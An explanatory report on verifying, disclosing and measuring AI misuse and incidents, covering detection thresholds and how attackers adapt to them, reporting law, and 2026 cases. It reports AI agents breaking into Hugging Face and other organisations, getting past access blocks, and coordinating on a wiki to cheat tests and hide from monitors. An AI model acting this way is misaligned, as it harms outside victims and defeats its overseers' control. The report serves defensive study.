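The next step is to check that the person exists and said what the article claims. Ervin B. Hoskins, one of the journalists invented by an Iranian influence operation, called himself an American freelance writer, but Instagram's transparency page placed his account in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Real names need checking too. A Russian-run site that posed as an Israeli think tank credited research on migration policy to an Australian professor of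 food science, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. An email to the professor would probably have exposed the false credit. OpenAI sampled 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of real academics' work, so the quality of the articles did not show whether the site was genuine.

The editor should then count independent origins separately for each part of the story. The three reporters may have spoken to the employee, the company and the bank, which gives three origins for the payment. But if all three heard about the cloned voice from one police officer, that part has only one origin. With the odds used above, the payment is 86% likely and the cloned voice 20%. The AI incident requires both, so it can't be more than 20% likely, however well the reporters have confirmed the payment. Similarly, reporters could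 confirm that the staged event in Peru took place without learning anything about who had arranged it.

Technical evidence can settle questions that more articles can't. In this case, it might be a recording of the call or a matching record at the company that runs the voice-cloning service. Suppose the company would find a record in 80% of real cases and 1% of false ones. A match multiplies the odds by 80 and raises the probability of the cloned voice from 20% to 95%. If the company searches honestly and finds nothing, the probability drops to 4.8%. If the company would deny the incident whether or not it happened, its denial leaves the probability at 20%.

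A victim may be telling the truth even if the provider finds no record of the incident. The fraudster may have run an open-weight model on a private computer, and the customers of the fake "Claude" service would have named the wrong provider in good faith. When a provider does find a record, it could use a Merkle proof to show an outside checker that the record belongs to the sealed log without exposing other customers' data.

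Screenshots and recordings are weaker evidence because people fake both. The Chinese user's chats suggested that AI-made "screenshots" had accompanied some of the false complaints. The Russian operation in Latin America produced fake documents and audio scripts, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. An editor should ask for the original file and find out who has had it since the event.

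The entry should record how confident the editor is in each part. The AI Incident Database already uses words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" in its titles. One of the classification schemes that it hosts also marks each label as "known" or "potential", as Sidhu and colleagues describe, but nobody has applied any scheme to the whole database. A fuller record would give the number of independent origins, the technical evidence and the date of the last check:

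| Part of the story | Independent origins | Technical evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee transferred €200,000 | 3 | Bank record | High |
| The caller used a cloned voice | 1 | None yet | Low |
| The clone came from a named company's system | 0 | None yet | None |

This matters most to researchers who download the entries and count them, since a count gives an "alleged" incident the same weight as a proven one. The database's separate "issues" category doesn't solve the problem, because it covers harms that nobody has yet seen happen, not reported harms that may be false. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that the category arose from a backlog of submissions that didn't meet the definition of an incident.

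Finally, incident databases should keep corrections and retractions visible. Middle East Monitor, a London-based news site, took down the articles that OpenAI had identified and began reviewing how it accepts submissions, according to VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles*. If a database only linked to such an article, readers would find a dead link and wouldn't know that the outlet had withdrawn it. The AI Incident Database avoids the dead link by storing the text of its sources. Its editors may choose whether to add a note about later developments, but they should be required to add one when a source is retracted.

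The OECD's system writes its summary when it adds an event, so a correction that appears two weeks later will probably become a separate event and leave the original summary unchanged. It would be better to mark the original entry as withdrawn and give the date and reason. If the database deleted the entry instead, researchers with an older copy would go on counting it. A visible reason also makes it harder for an adversary to get a true entry removed. If someone requests a removal based on a court order, the editor should confirm the order with the court.

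### Speed, and victims without documents

Careful checking takes time. OpenAI's public finding on the supposed Russian account came in October 2024, about four months after the post went viral and shortly before the election. The OECD's system handles events within four days, which is much more useful for warning people about a scam that is still running.

A database can publish early if it marks the entry as provisional and sets a date for a second check. A warning needs less evidence than a permanent record. If a false warning does one unit of harm and failing to warn of a real incident does nine, a warning is worthwhile whenever the report is more than 10% likely to be true. The cloned-voice story, at 20%, would qualify for a warning, but it should not yet count towards statistics on voice cloning.

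Some checks have to start quickly because a provider may delete ordinary conversations after as little as 30 days. If an editor waits two months for more articles before contacting the provider, the logs may be gone. The editor's first message should ask the provider to preserve any relevant records, even if the editor still doubts the story.

Strict rules can also exclude real victims. If a real incident has an independent 50% chance of drawing each of three possible reports, a rule that requires all three will exclude seven out of eight real incidents on average. It would exclude incidents at obscure companies most often, since reporters seldom cover them. A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring system may have only the rejection letter as evidence. Sidhu and colleagues note that little work has been done on supporting voluntary reports from the public, for example from people who lack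 the technical knowledge to describe what happened. Mandatory reporting by companies would reveal some of these cases, but only those that the company recognises and admits.

The database should accept such accounts as low-confidence reports, keep them out of its main counts, and help people collect evidence. This category will be the easiest for adversaries to fill, so it needs random checks and limits on linked submitters, much like a provider's review queue. A leaderboard that rewards the number of submissions undermines these safeguards. Crediting people only for reports that have passed a check would be safer.

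Several weak reports can together be strong evidence. Suppose that a rejected applicant's complaint only doubles the odds that a hiring system is faulty. If the odds start at 1 to 20, one complaint raises the probability of a fault to 9%, but eight from unconnected people raise it to 93%. The editor would have to establish that the people are unconnected. The accounts that complained about a ChatGPT leak also looked like separate victims at first.

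## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and when

An editor who asks a provider to confirm a story depends on what the provider is willing to reveal. If the provider explains how it found an incident, other companies can search for the same signs and outsiders can check its account, but the people it caught can also read the explanation.

Publishing details of an operation can help other companies recognise the actor behind it. After Anthropic published details of an influence operation, OpenAI recognised the actor as one it had disrupted the year before, according to OpenAI's October 2025 threat report. Publication can also correct mistakes. In October 2024 OpenAI described "Stop News", a Russian operation aimed at Africa and the UK, and put it in category 3 of the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites seemed to have agreed to partnerships with it. Other researchers, including the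 French agency VIGINUM, then found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited flaws in the websites to add content without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered its rating to category 2 in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

### Evidence that adversaries adapt

The October 2025 report describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who told ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes. OpenAI says this was "potentially" a response to its disruptions or to online discussion of how to recognize AI writing. People had been discussing em-dashes for months, so the scammers could have learned about them without reading anything from a provider. The evidence that adversaries read published rules is clearer. A scam operation that was very likely Nigerian pointed the model to a platform's public terms of service and asked it to check whether draft advertisements complied.

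OpenAI also says that large scam centres very often restart after a disruption and change some of their behaviour, probably to avoid detection. But operators can infer from a ban alone that something gave them away. If a provider bans an operation and publishes a report about it at about the same time, later changes could be a response to either.

Stop News is the best-documented case of this problem. It returned with far fewer AI-generated images and more text and scripts for short videos. VIGINUM observed that its use of such images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The timing fits with the operators having read the reports, but they had also lost accounts and were trying out other companies' video tools. They kept using the fake outlets that OpenAI had named, which is odd if they had studied the report in order to hide. They had little audience to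 protect, since the main X account of their Newstop Africa brand had 172 followers in August 2025.

A provider could better judge whether a returning operator has read its report by publishing a random half of the signals it used. Suppose it publishes two of four, and an operator who hasn't read the report has a 30% chance of changing each signal. The chance that this operator changes only the two published signals is 0.3² × 0.7², or about 4%. If an operator who has read the report has a 90% chance of changing each published signal, the chance of the same pattern is 0.9² × 0.7², or about 40%. Seeing this pattern once would therefore multiply the odds that the operator had read the report by nine. No provider is known to have run such a test.

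### When secrecy works

The main argument against secrecy is that it doesn't last. If a service refuses requests above a set suspicion score, and an attacker can adjust the score at will, each attempt halves the range in which the threshold could lie. Seven attempts are enough to locate it to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real attackers can't adjust scores that precisely, but some will make many attempts, as the lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests did. Meanwhile, honest outsiders, who don't probe the system, have to take the provider's claims about it on trust. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

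Secrecy works better for signals that lead only to a later investigation. An operator who loses an account three weeks after a mistake doesn't know which of several hundred requests caused the ban, and has to risk another account to find out. Publishing signals such as working hours or a shared proxy could make them useless within days.

Whether to disclose a detection signal depends mostly on how soon adversaries would discover it anyway. A provider gains little by hiding a rule that every refusal reveals, but it has good reason to hide a signal that operators never see being used, provided someone independent can check that the signal works.

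### Strategic classification

In 2016 Moritz Hardt and co-authors published a mathematical model of how people adjust to a known rule, which they called strategic classification. The provider announces a rule, and each person then decides whether changing their behaviour to pass it is worth the trouble. Let passing be worth g to an attacker, and let lowering the suspicion score cost c per unit. Lowering the score by d costs c·d, so it pays as long as

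d < g/c

With g = 1 and c = 5, attackers will lower their scores by up to 0.2. If the detector flags scores above 0.8, attackers whose requests would naturally score up to 1.0 can avoid being flagged. To catch everyone who would naturally score above 0.8, the provider has to lower the threshold to 0.6. If 0.5% of harmless users score above 0.8 and 3% score above 0.6, this change raises false positives from 5,000 to 30,000 per million harmless users.

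The sixfold rise assumes that harmless users don't react. If they know the rule, and rewording takes them the same effort and brings them the same benefit as it does attackers, those scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 will reword their requests and pass, so the detector will still flag only the original 0.5%. Harmless users then spend effort on rewording but avoid the extra false alarms. This is a reason to tell them the rule, because they are less likely than attackers to discover it by trial.

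Instead of lowering the threshold, the provider could raise c by making evasion harder. If evasion required new infrastructure rather than new wording, and c rose to 20, attackers could lower their scores by only 0.05 and a threshold of 0.75 would be enough. This is better when many harmless users score just below the current threshold and the extra burden falls mainly on attackers. Checking every user's identity raises c but also burdens harmless users. Giving more weight to proxies shared with banned accounts doesn't affect most of them.

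Against an attacker with a lot to gain, moving the threshold doesn't work at all. With g = 4 and c = 5, the attacker can lower the score by 0.8, so the threshold would have to fall to zero and the detector would flag practically everyone. The provider then has to raise c or reduce g, for example by limiting what new accounts can do. (If an attacker lowers the score by giving up the harmful part of the task, the detector has succeeded.)

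Later research examines whether the provider should announce the rule at all. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the difference in prediction error between a hidden classifier and a published one. They give a condition under which hiding the classifier makes it less accurate. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies users who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the classifier can multiply the worst-case limit on the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets the weight of the older versions. With γ = 0.9, the limit is ten times as high, although actual mistakes may rise much less.

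These results don't settle the matter for AI misuse. Ghalme and colleagues have cases like credit scoring in mind, where an applicant can't easily reapply under many names. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that a decision-maker benefits more from transparency when people respond to a rule in their own interest, but more from hiding its random choices in the ordinary adversarial setting, where an opponent picks the hardest cases. A provider faces a mix of the two, which suggests explaining the general rule to users but never revealing which conversations it will audit at random.

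The provider can also reveal only part of the rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) treats the choice of what to reveal as part of designing the classifier, and argues that full disclosure isn't always best. Suppose the provider says only that its threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and the true value is 0.8. With g = 1 and c = 5, an attacker at 0.9 could pass by spending 0.5, but would have to spend 1.5 to get down to 0.6 and be certain of passing, which is more than passing is worth. The provider deters this attacker without adding false positives. This advantage disappears if the attacker is willing to gamble or has a few cheap accounts to test with.

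### What to release to whom

The following defaults are a judgement rather than an industry standard:

| Material | Public | Vetted partners | Auditors and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case narrative | After the ban, without signals that still work | At once | In full |
| Technical indicators, such as addresses and file hashes | Once the operators have abandoned them | At once | On request |
| Error rates | By broad category, at fixed intervals | In more detail for signals they share | In full, with the test data |
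| Exact rules and thresholds | Only if users could easily discover them | Rarely | In full, with access to test them |

OpenAI's practice in October 2025 was close to the first two rows. It published accounts of its malware and phishing cases and passed relevant indicators to industry partners.

Partners should get indicators before the public does. Suppose a signal catches ten cases a week at each provider that uses it, and stops working once operators discover it. They would discover it by trial after 20 weeks if it were kept secret, or within four weeks if it were published. If one provider keeps the signal secret, it catches 200 cases. If it publishes the signal and four other providers use it, the five together also catch 200. If it shares the signal only with those four, and leaks shorten its life to 15 weeks, they catch 750. Confidential sharing is worse than secrecy only if leaks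 shorten the signal's life to less than four weeks.

Partners can use an indicator, but they have little reason to check whether the provider's public claims are true. That job falls to auditors, who need to be independent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review, which covered about a week of events, left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued afterwards, and allowed only a few days on site. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies they investigate for continued access.

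California has since enacted two laws that could help. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). How much they help with secret detection rules will depend largely on whether auditors can run their own tests or only read documents that the company has picked.

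Anyone whose systems an AI agent has entered should hear about it before partners, auditors or the public. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to telling vendors and maintainers about flaws it finds in their software, but it does not cover damage that the company's own agents do. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When the moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. Prompt notice from OpenAI would have put the moderators in touch with someone who could stop the agents.

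### What published statistics can give away

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even if a regulator publishes only aggregate figures, someone who can submit reports may be able to work out a competitor's details from them. Suppose the regulator publishes the average loss for any type of incident with at least five reports. A competitor has filed the only report of one type, so the regulator publishes nothing about that type. An adversary then files four false reports of the same type, each with a loss of €1 million, and the regulator publishes an average of €2.4 million. The five losses add up to €12 million, so the adversary can subtract its own €4 million and learn that the competitor reported a loss of €8 million.

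The attack on Anthropic's Clio summaries works on a similar principle. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) now report in *CLIOPATRA* that it recovered medical histories in up to 65% of cases, higher than the 39% given earlier. They again used synthetic patients and a local copy of the system. In August 2026 Anthropic began a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with Clio, and it published the resulting summaries. An outside audit couldn't re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider researchers or their acquaintances adding conversations to expose somebody. The privacy of the summaries would then depend mainly on how hard it is to add enough conversations. An attack could possibly require millions, but adversaries with thousands of accounts may manage that.

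A regulator can make this harder by counting verified organisations instead of reports. It can also add random noise to the published figures, as in differential privacy. The adversary can still subtract its own reports, but the noise stays in the result. But noise also hides small numbers. If it typically shifts a count by one or two, readers can still tell 200 incidents from 300, but not one from none. Outsiders most need to know about rare and serious incidents, so a regulator should describe these individually, after removing confidential details and consulting the company.

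### Legal triggers and deadlines

Companies aren't always free to choose what they disclose, to whom or when. Sidhu and colleagues set out the duties in EU and US law, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the main deadlines in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start date |
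|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 August 2026 |
| EU general-purpose AI code | A serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for the breach, 15 for the harm | August 2025, for signatories |
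| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The 72-hour figure comes from Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before the legislature amended it. Article 73's force also remains uncertain until the EU's postponed high-risk requirements start to apply in December 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares a similar Illinois law with those of California and New York.

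Under the EU code, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a company that investigates slowly also reports late. These reports go to the authorities rather than the public. Article 73 reports normally go to national market surveillance authorities, or to the EU's AI Office if the provider built the system on its own general-purpose model. California's go to its Office of Emergency Services, except that reports of imminent danger go to whichever authority is appropriate. Other defenders may therefore learn nothing from an incident even when a company reports it on time.

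### Compromises that cause no listed harm

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as an event that kills at least 50 people, involves a chemical or biological weapon, or causes theft or damage worth over $1 billion. Only the fourth, a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, can apply before anyone suffers harm.

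This is how the rules seem to apply to some plausible cases, though no authority has ruled on most of them:

| Event | Article 73 | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaks trade secrets after reading a malicious email | Probably not | Unclear | No |
| An intruder copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Probably, within 5 days | No |
| Agents break into another company during a test | Probably not | Probably, within 5 days | Probably not |
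| Agents fill a dormant wiki with messages | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| A deployed model hides its actions from its developer | Not without harm | Unclear | Only if catastrophic risk has materially increased |

The third case is the Hugging Face breach, which SB 53 didn't cover. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The fourth part arguably applies if the agents hid their actions, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But the developer is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

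The wiki incident shows what a company may do when no rule clearly applies. OpenAI confirmed it publicly only after Reuters reported it, and Reuters' sources said the leadership had known for weeks. Nolan reports that two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them says it refused to answer. The European Commission had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. OpenAI said that it had treated the episode as misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend, and that the industry had no clear standard for disclosing such behavior.

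California may expand the types of AI incidents that must be reported. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations he published on 18 November include expanded incident reporting, but they are not yet law.

A trigger based on compromise would require a report whenever an agent enters a system without permission or someone takes control of the agent, whether or not harm follows. This would produce many more reports, most of them minor, and companies would worry that reporting would expose them. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU aviation law, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, avoids punishing the people who report, and removes identifying details. AI regulators could similarly accept a short confidential notice for a compromise and require a full report only if harm follows or the same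 weakness turns up elsewhere.

### Disclosure in stages

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and reports on six incidents. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

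This is a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier disclosures, which it calls "ad hoc." One of the six incidents dated from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. But the slow track, which has no deadline, is for cases that affect third parties, and these are the incidents outsiders most need to hear about. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have gone on that track. The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI decides which track each case belongs to.

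A complex case may need months of investigation, but the provider can release what it knows in stages. For an agent that has broken into another company, a reasonable schedule might be:

| Time after discovery | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | The affected company | Times, accounts and addresses, so that it can stop the intrusion and preserve its logs |
| 5 days | Regulator | What the provider knows, what it doesn't, and whether the activity has stopped |
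| 1 week | Vetted partners | Indicators they can search for |
| 12 business days | Public | What happened and who was affected, without signals that still work |
| 6 months | Public | The withheld signals, the causes and any corrections |

When a provider delays disclosure, it should set an end date in advance and give the regulator a reason for any extension. Otherwise it could cite "security reasons" indefinitely to avoid embarrassment. Some detection signals will still work after six months, and an auditor could confirm that before the provider withholds them for longer.

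At the first public stage, the provider can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the material it is withholding, adding random text to the material first so that nobody can identify the contents by testing guesses. When the provider releases the rest, anyone can check that it hasn't rewritten its account since.

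## Measuring what the detection misses

Even if a company discloses every incident it finds, estimating how many it missed requires evidence that doesn't depend on its own alerts.

### What a falling count can mean

The number of incidents a provider finds is the true number multiplied by its recall. Suppose a provider confirmed 160 incidents last year and 96 this year:

| | Real incidents | Recall | Incidents found |
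|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| This year, if misuse fell | 120 | 80% | 96 |
| This year, if evasion improved | 200 | 48% | 96 |
| This year, if misuse rose and evasion improved | 240 | 40% | 96 |

Nobody can tell from the count alone whether misuse fell by 40%, stayed level or rose by 20%. Other evidence can separate these cases, because it should look different in each:

| Further evidence | If misuse fell | If evasion improved |
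|---|---|---|
| Incidents that outsiders report first | Fall roughly in proportion | Stay level or rise |
| Harmless test incidents that the provider plants | The detector catches as many as before | The detector catches fewer, if the tests copy the new methods |
| A search of stored logs with methods the detector doesn't use | Finds few new cases | Finds many |

A provider should count only outside reports it can trace to its own models, because operators may have moved to another provider. A count can also fall because fewer people are reviewing alerts, so the provider should publish the hours of review with the count.

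Incident counts can rise because people search harder. In July 2026, the number of organisations that Anthropic knew its models had broken into rose from zero to three in two days because the company had started to look. The earliest break-in dated from April.

### Who found the 2026 incidents

In the cloud-service study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, by Yan and co-authors (2025), people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors the other 61.7%. But the study could include only incidents that somebody reported. If there were another 500 unreported incidents for every 1,000 reported ones, the monitors' share of the total would be 41%. (They might have caught some of the others later, if people hadn't been quicker.)

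The best-documented cases of 2026 involve AI agents that broke into other people's systems during tests or research tasks. Blank cells are unknown.

| Case | Date of event | Date of discovery | Discoverer | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
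| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | | | |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | Anthropic | After 31 August |
| OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki with messages | About two months, including June | By June | The wiki's moderators | By 7 September |

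Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model was sorting its security alerts, and several signals that fitted together exposed the attack. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led OpenAI to discover the intrusion on 19 July, almost eight days after the agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. This timing agrees with the unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, who said OpenAI hadn't noticed for a week.

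Even then, the alert concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure, parts of which agents were taking over by 19 July. OpenAI says that nothing at the time connected this to Hugging Face. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

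Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs and failed to act on them. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents that were scanning the internal network. Staff correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, then advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded a server that supplied them with software. Responders rebuilt the server after finding that agents had gained administrator access. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

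If success were measured by counting alerts, OpenAI's detection would qualify, because it produced a warning two weeks before the break-in. The failure was in deciding what the alert meant and who should act on it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet grasped how important the agents' messages were.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that nobody at Anthropic noticed the break-ins while they were happening, and neither did the two victims the company had managed to reach. One model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its July review. Anthropic discovered the earliest of the three incidents at least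 12 weeks after it happened.

That review covered 141,006 test runs but missed an incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked some. Staff came across the overlooked runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a break-in from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

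The second search is good evidence that Anthropic's stored transcripts don't contain many more break-ins of this kind. But if an incident left no trace that the first stage could detect, its transcripts would have been among the 98% that Claude never reviewed.

Outsiders can't calculate how long detection took in the Medicare case because the record is incomplete. AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* gives the date of the event but not the date of discovery. It says that the agent reportedly got around repeated access blocks while researching spending on medicines, and that OpenAI notified the Australian authorities.

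Outside researchers had an unusually easy job in the wiki case. Nolan reports that they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and that about half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. An adversary trying to stay hidden would be unlikely to choose such names.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Anthropic has tested its new monitors on its own known incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three of the main incidents, and the classifiers in Anthropic's programming agent would have stopped two. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI incident. The model had reasoned that the internet it could reach was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

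These tests show only whether a monitor would catch the same incident again. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that defences that had passed fixed tests often failed against attackers who adapted to them. An adaptive test addresses this by letting attackers study the detector and change their methods, but its result depends heavily on the test conditions.

Test results depend on what the attackers know, so it is worth using two teams. One learns only what a customer could learn from refusals and bans, and the other has the detector's design and sees its scores. If the detector catches 90% of the first team's attacks and 40% of the second's, much of its performance depends on secrecy, and the provider knows roughly how much detection it would lose if that information leaked.

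The attackers' budget matters just as much. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attempts, each attempt uses up a €20 account, and the attempts are independent. An attacker will then need 20 attempts on average, which cost €400. That is a good defence against a fraudster who hopes to make €300, but hardly any defence against a state agency. If the provider links accounts, the attempts are not independent, because failures give it more evidence, as the two-month red-teaming exercise showed. The test should therefore run the attacks against a system that uses evidence from earlier ones.

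After each repair to the detector, the attackers need to design new attacks. Suppose that 40 of 100 attacks get through in the first round. The provider repairs the detector, and only two of the original 100 now get through. If 30 of 100 new attacks get through, recall against these attackers is 70%, although rerunning the old attacks would give 98%. Testing should end with a round of new attacks, and the provider should publish the result of that round before repairing the detector again.

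The harmless traffic in the test must resemble what the detector will face, including attack-like requests from penetration testers and security students. Evaluators should use this traffic to choose a threshold that gives a set false positive rate, say 0.01%, and adjust the threshold after every repair to keep that rate the same. Otherwise, a rise in recall from 70% to 85% after a repair may have come entirely from a lower threshold.

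The attackers should also be allowed to send decoys. The test then needs to limit how many alerts the reviewers can read, and an attack should count as caught only if a reviewer reads the alert for it.

Reported times to detection can be misleading because they leave out attacks that nobody catches. Suppose that a test runs for 30 days and the detector catches six of ten attacks, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 days. The average for those six is 5.3 days, but the median for all ten is between 8 and 13 days, because the other four would have taken more than 30 days to detect, if they were detected at all. A report is clearer if it gives the share of all attacks caught within an hour, a day and a week.

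The testers should record four timestamps for each attack: when the harm began, when the alert came, when a person understood it, and when someone stopped the activity. In OpenAI's case, the record for the 27 June network scan would show a short delay before the first alert and no timestamp for the last step, because staff let the test continue.

### Planting test incidents

An adaptive test usually runs on a copy of the system, with people who know they are taking part. To measure detection under ordinary conditions, a provider can plant harmless imitations of incidents in its live traffic without telling the reviewers, then count how many they find.

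The number planted limits what the result can prove. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If reviewers miss none of 60 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on their miss rate is 4.9%. If they miss three, it rises to about 12%. With no misses in n trials, the bound is approximately 3/n when n is large, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 trials. A classifier that would have stopped all three known incidents could still have a miss rate of up to 63% at the same confidence level, even if those incidents were a random sample.

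Sixty runs of one script are closer to a single trial than to 60. Even 60 varied trials give a bound only for the kinds of incident that the provider planted. Suppose that these kinds make up 70% of real incidents, and that nobody has tested the other 30%. The overall miss rate could then be as high as

0.7 × 4.9% + 0.3 × 100% = 33%

The provider will naturally plant the kinds of incidents it knows about, and the untested 30% probably includes the methods adversaries have developed to avoid detection. Outsiders who have never seen the detector's training data should therefore design some of the planted incidents.

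Planted incidents should also arrive at inconvenient times. The attack on Hugging Face ran over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Planted incidents can also reveal whether the investigators' tools work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attacker's log with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack, so the company had to switch to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. A planted incident would have exposed this problem beforehand.

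A planted incident can do real harm if the testers are careless. Anthropic's break-ins happened in exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In one, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. Testers should own every system a planted incident might reach, and check the network limits themselves instead of relying on a contractor's description. They should also keep planted incidents out of the detector's training data and the published counts.

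If the adversary is an AI agent, planting an incident means giving the agent an opportunity to misbehave, and it may recognise the test. When Anthropic re-created the PyPI incident in a simulation, two newer models still took harmful actions, though less often than the original model, and only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems. A monitor that catches agents in such a test may do worse against an agent that believes its actions are real and has a reason to hide them.

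### Estimating the total from two channels

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many incidents nobody has found. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. For AI incidents, the two catches can be a provider's logs and the public reports about its models.

Suppose that the logs reveal 200 incidents, public reports reveal 80, and 40 are on both lists. The logs therefore contain half of the publicly reported incidents. If they also contain half of all the others, the total must be twice 200:

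N = 200 × 80 / 40 = 400

| | In public reports | Not in public reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the logs | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not found in the logs | 40 | 160 (estimated) | 200 |
| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The two lists together contain 240 different incidents, so the estimate adds 160 that are on neither.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's chance of appearing in public reports is the same whether or not the logs reveal it. Adversaries break this assumption, because an operator careful enough to split work over many accounts will probably also avoid leaving public evidence. Suppose operators who evade both channels cause another 300 incidents. The three numbers in the formula don't change, so the estimate stays at 400, but the true total is 700. The provider would believe its recall was 50% when it was 29%.

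Anthropic's three break-ins were incidents of this kind until July 2026. Its monitoring hadn't flagged them, and the victims it reached hadn't noticed anything to report. If someone had made a capture-recapture estimate in June, neither list would have included them.

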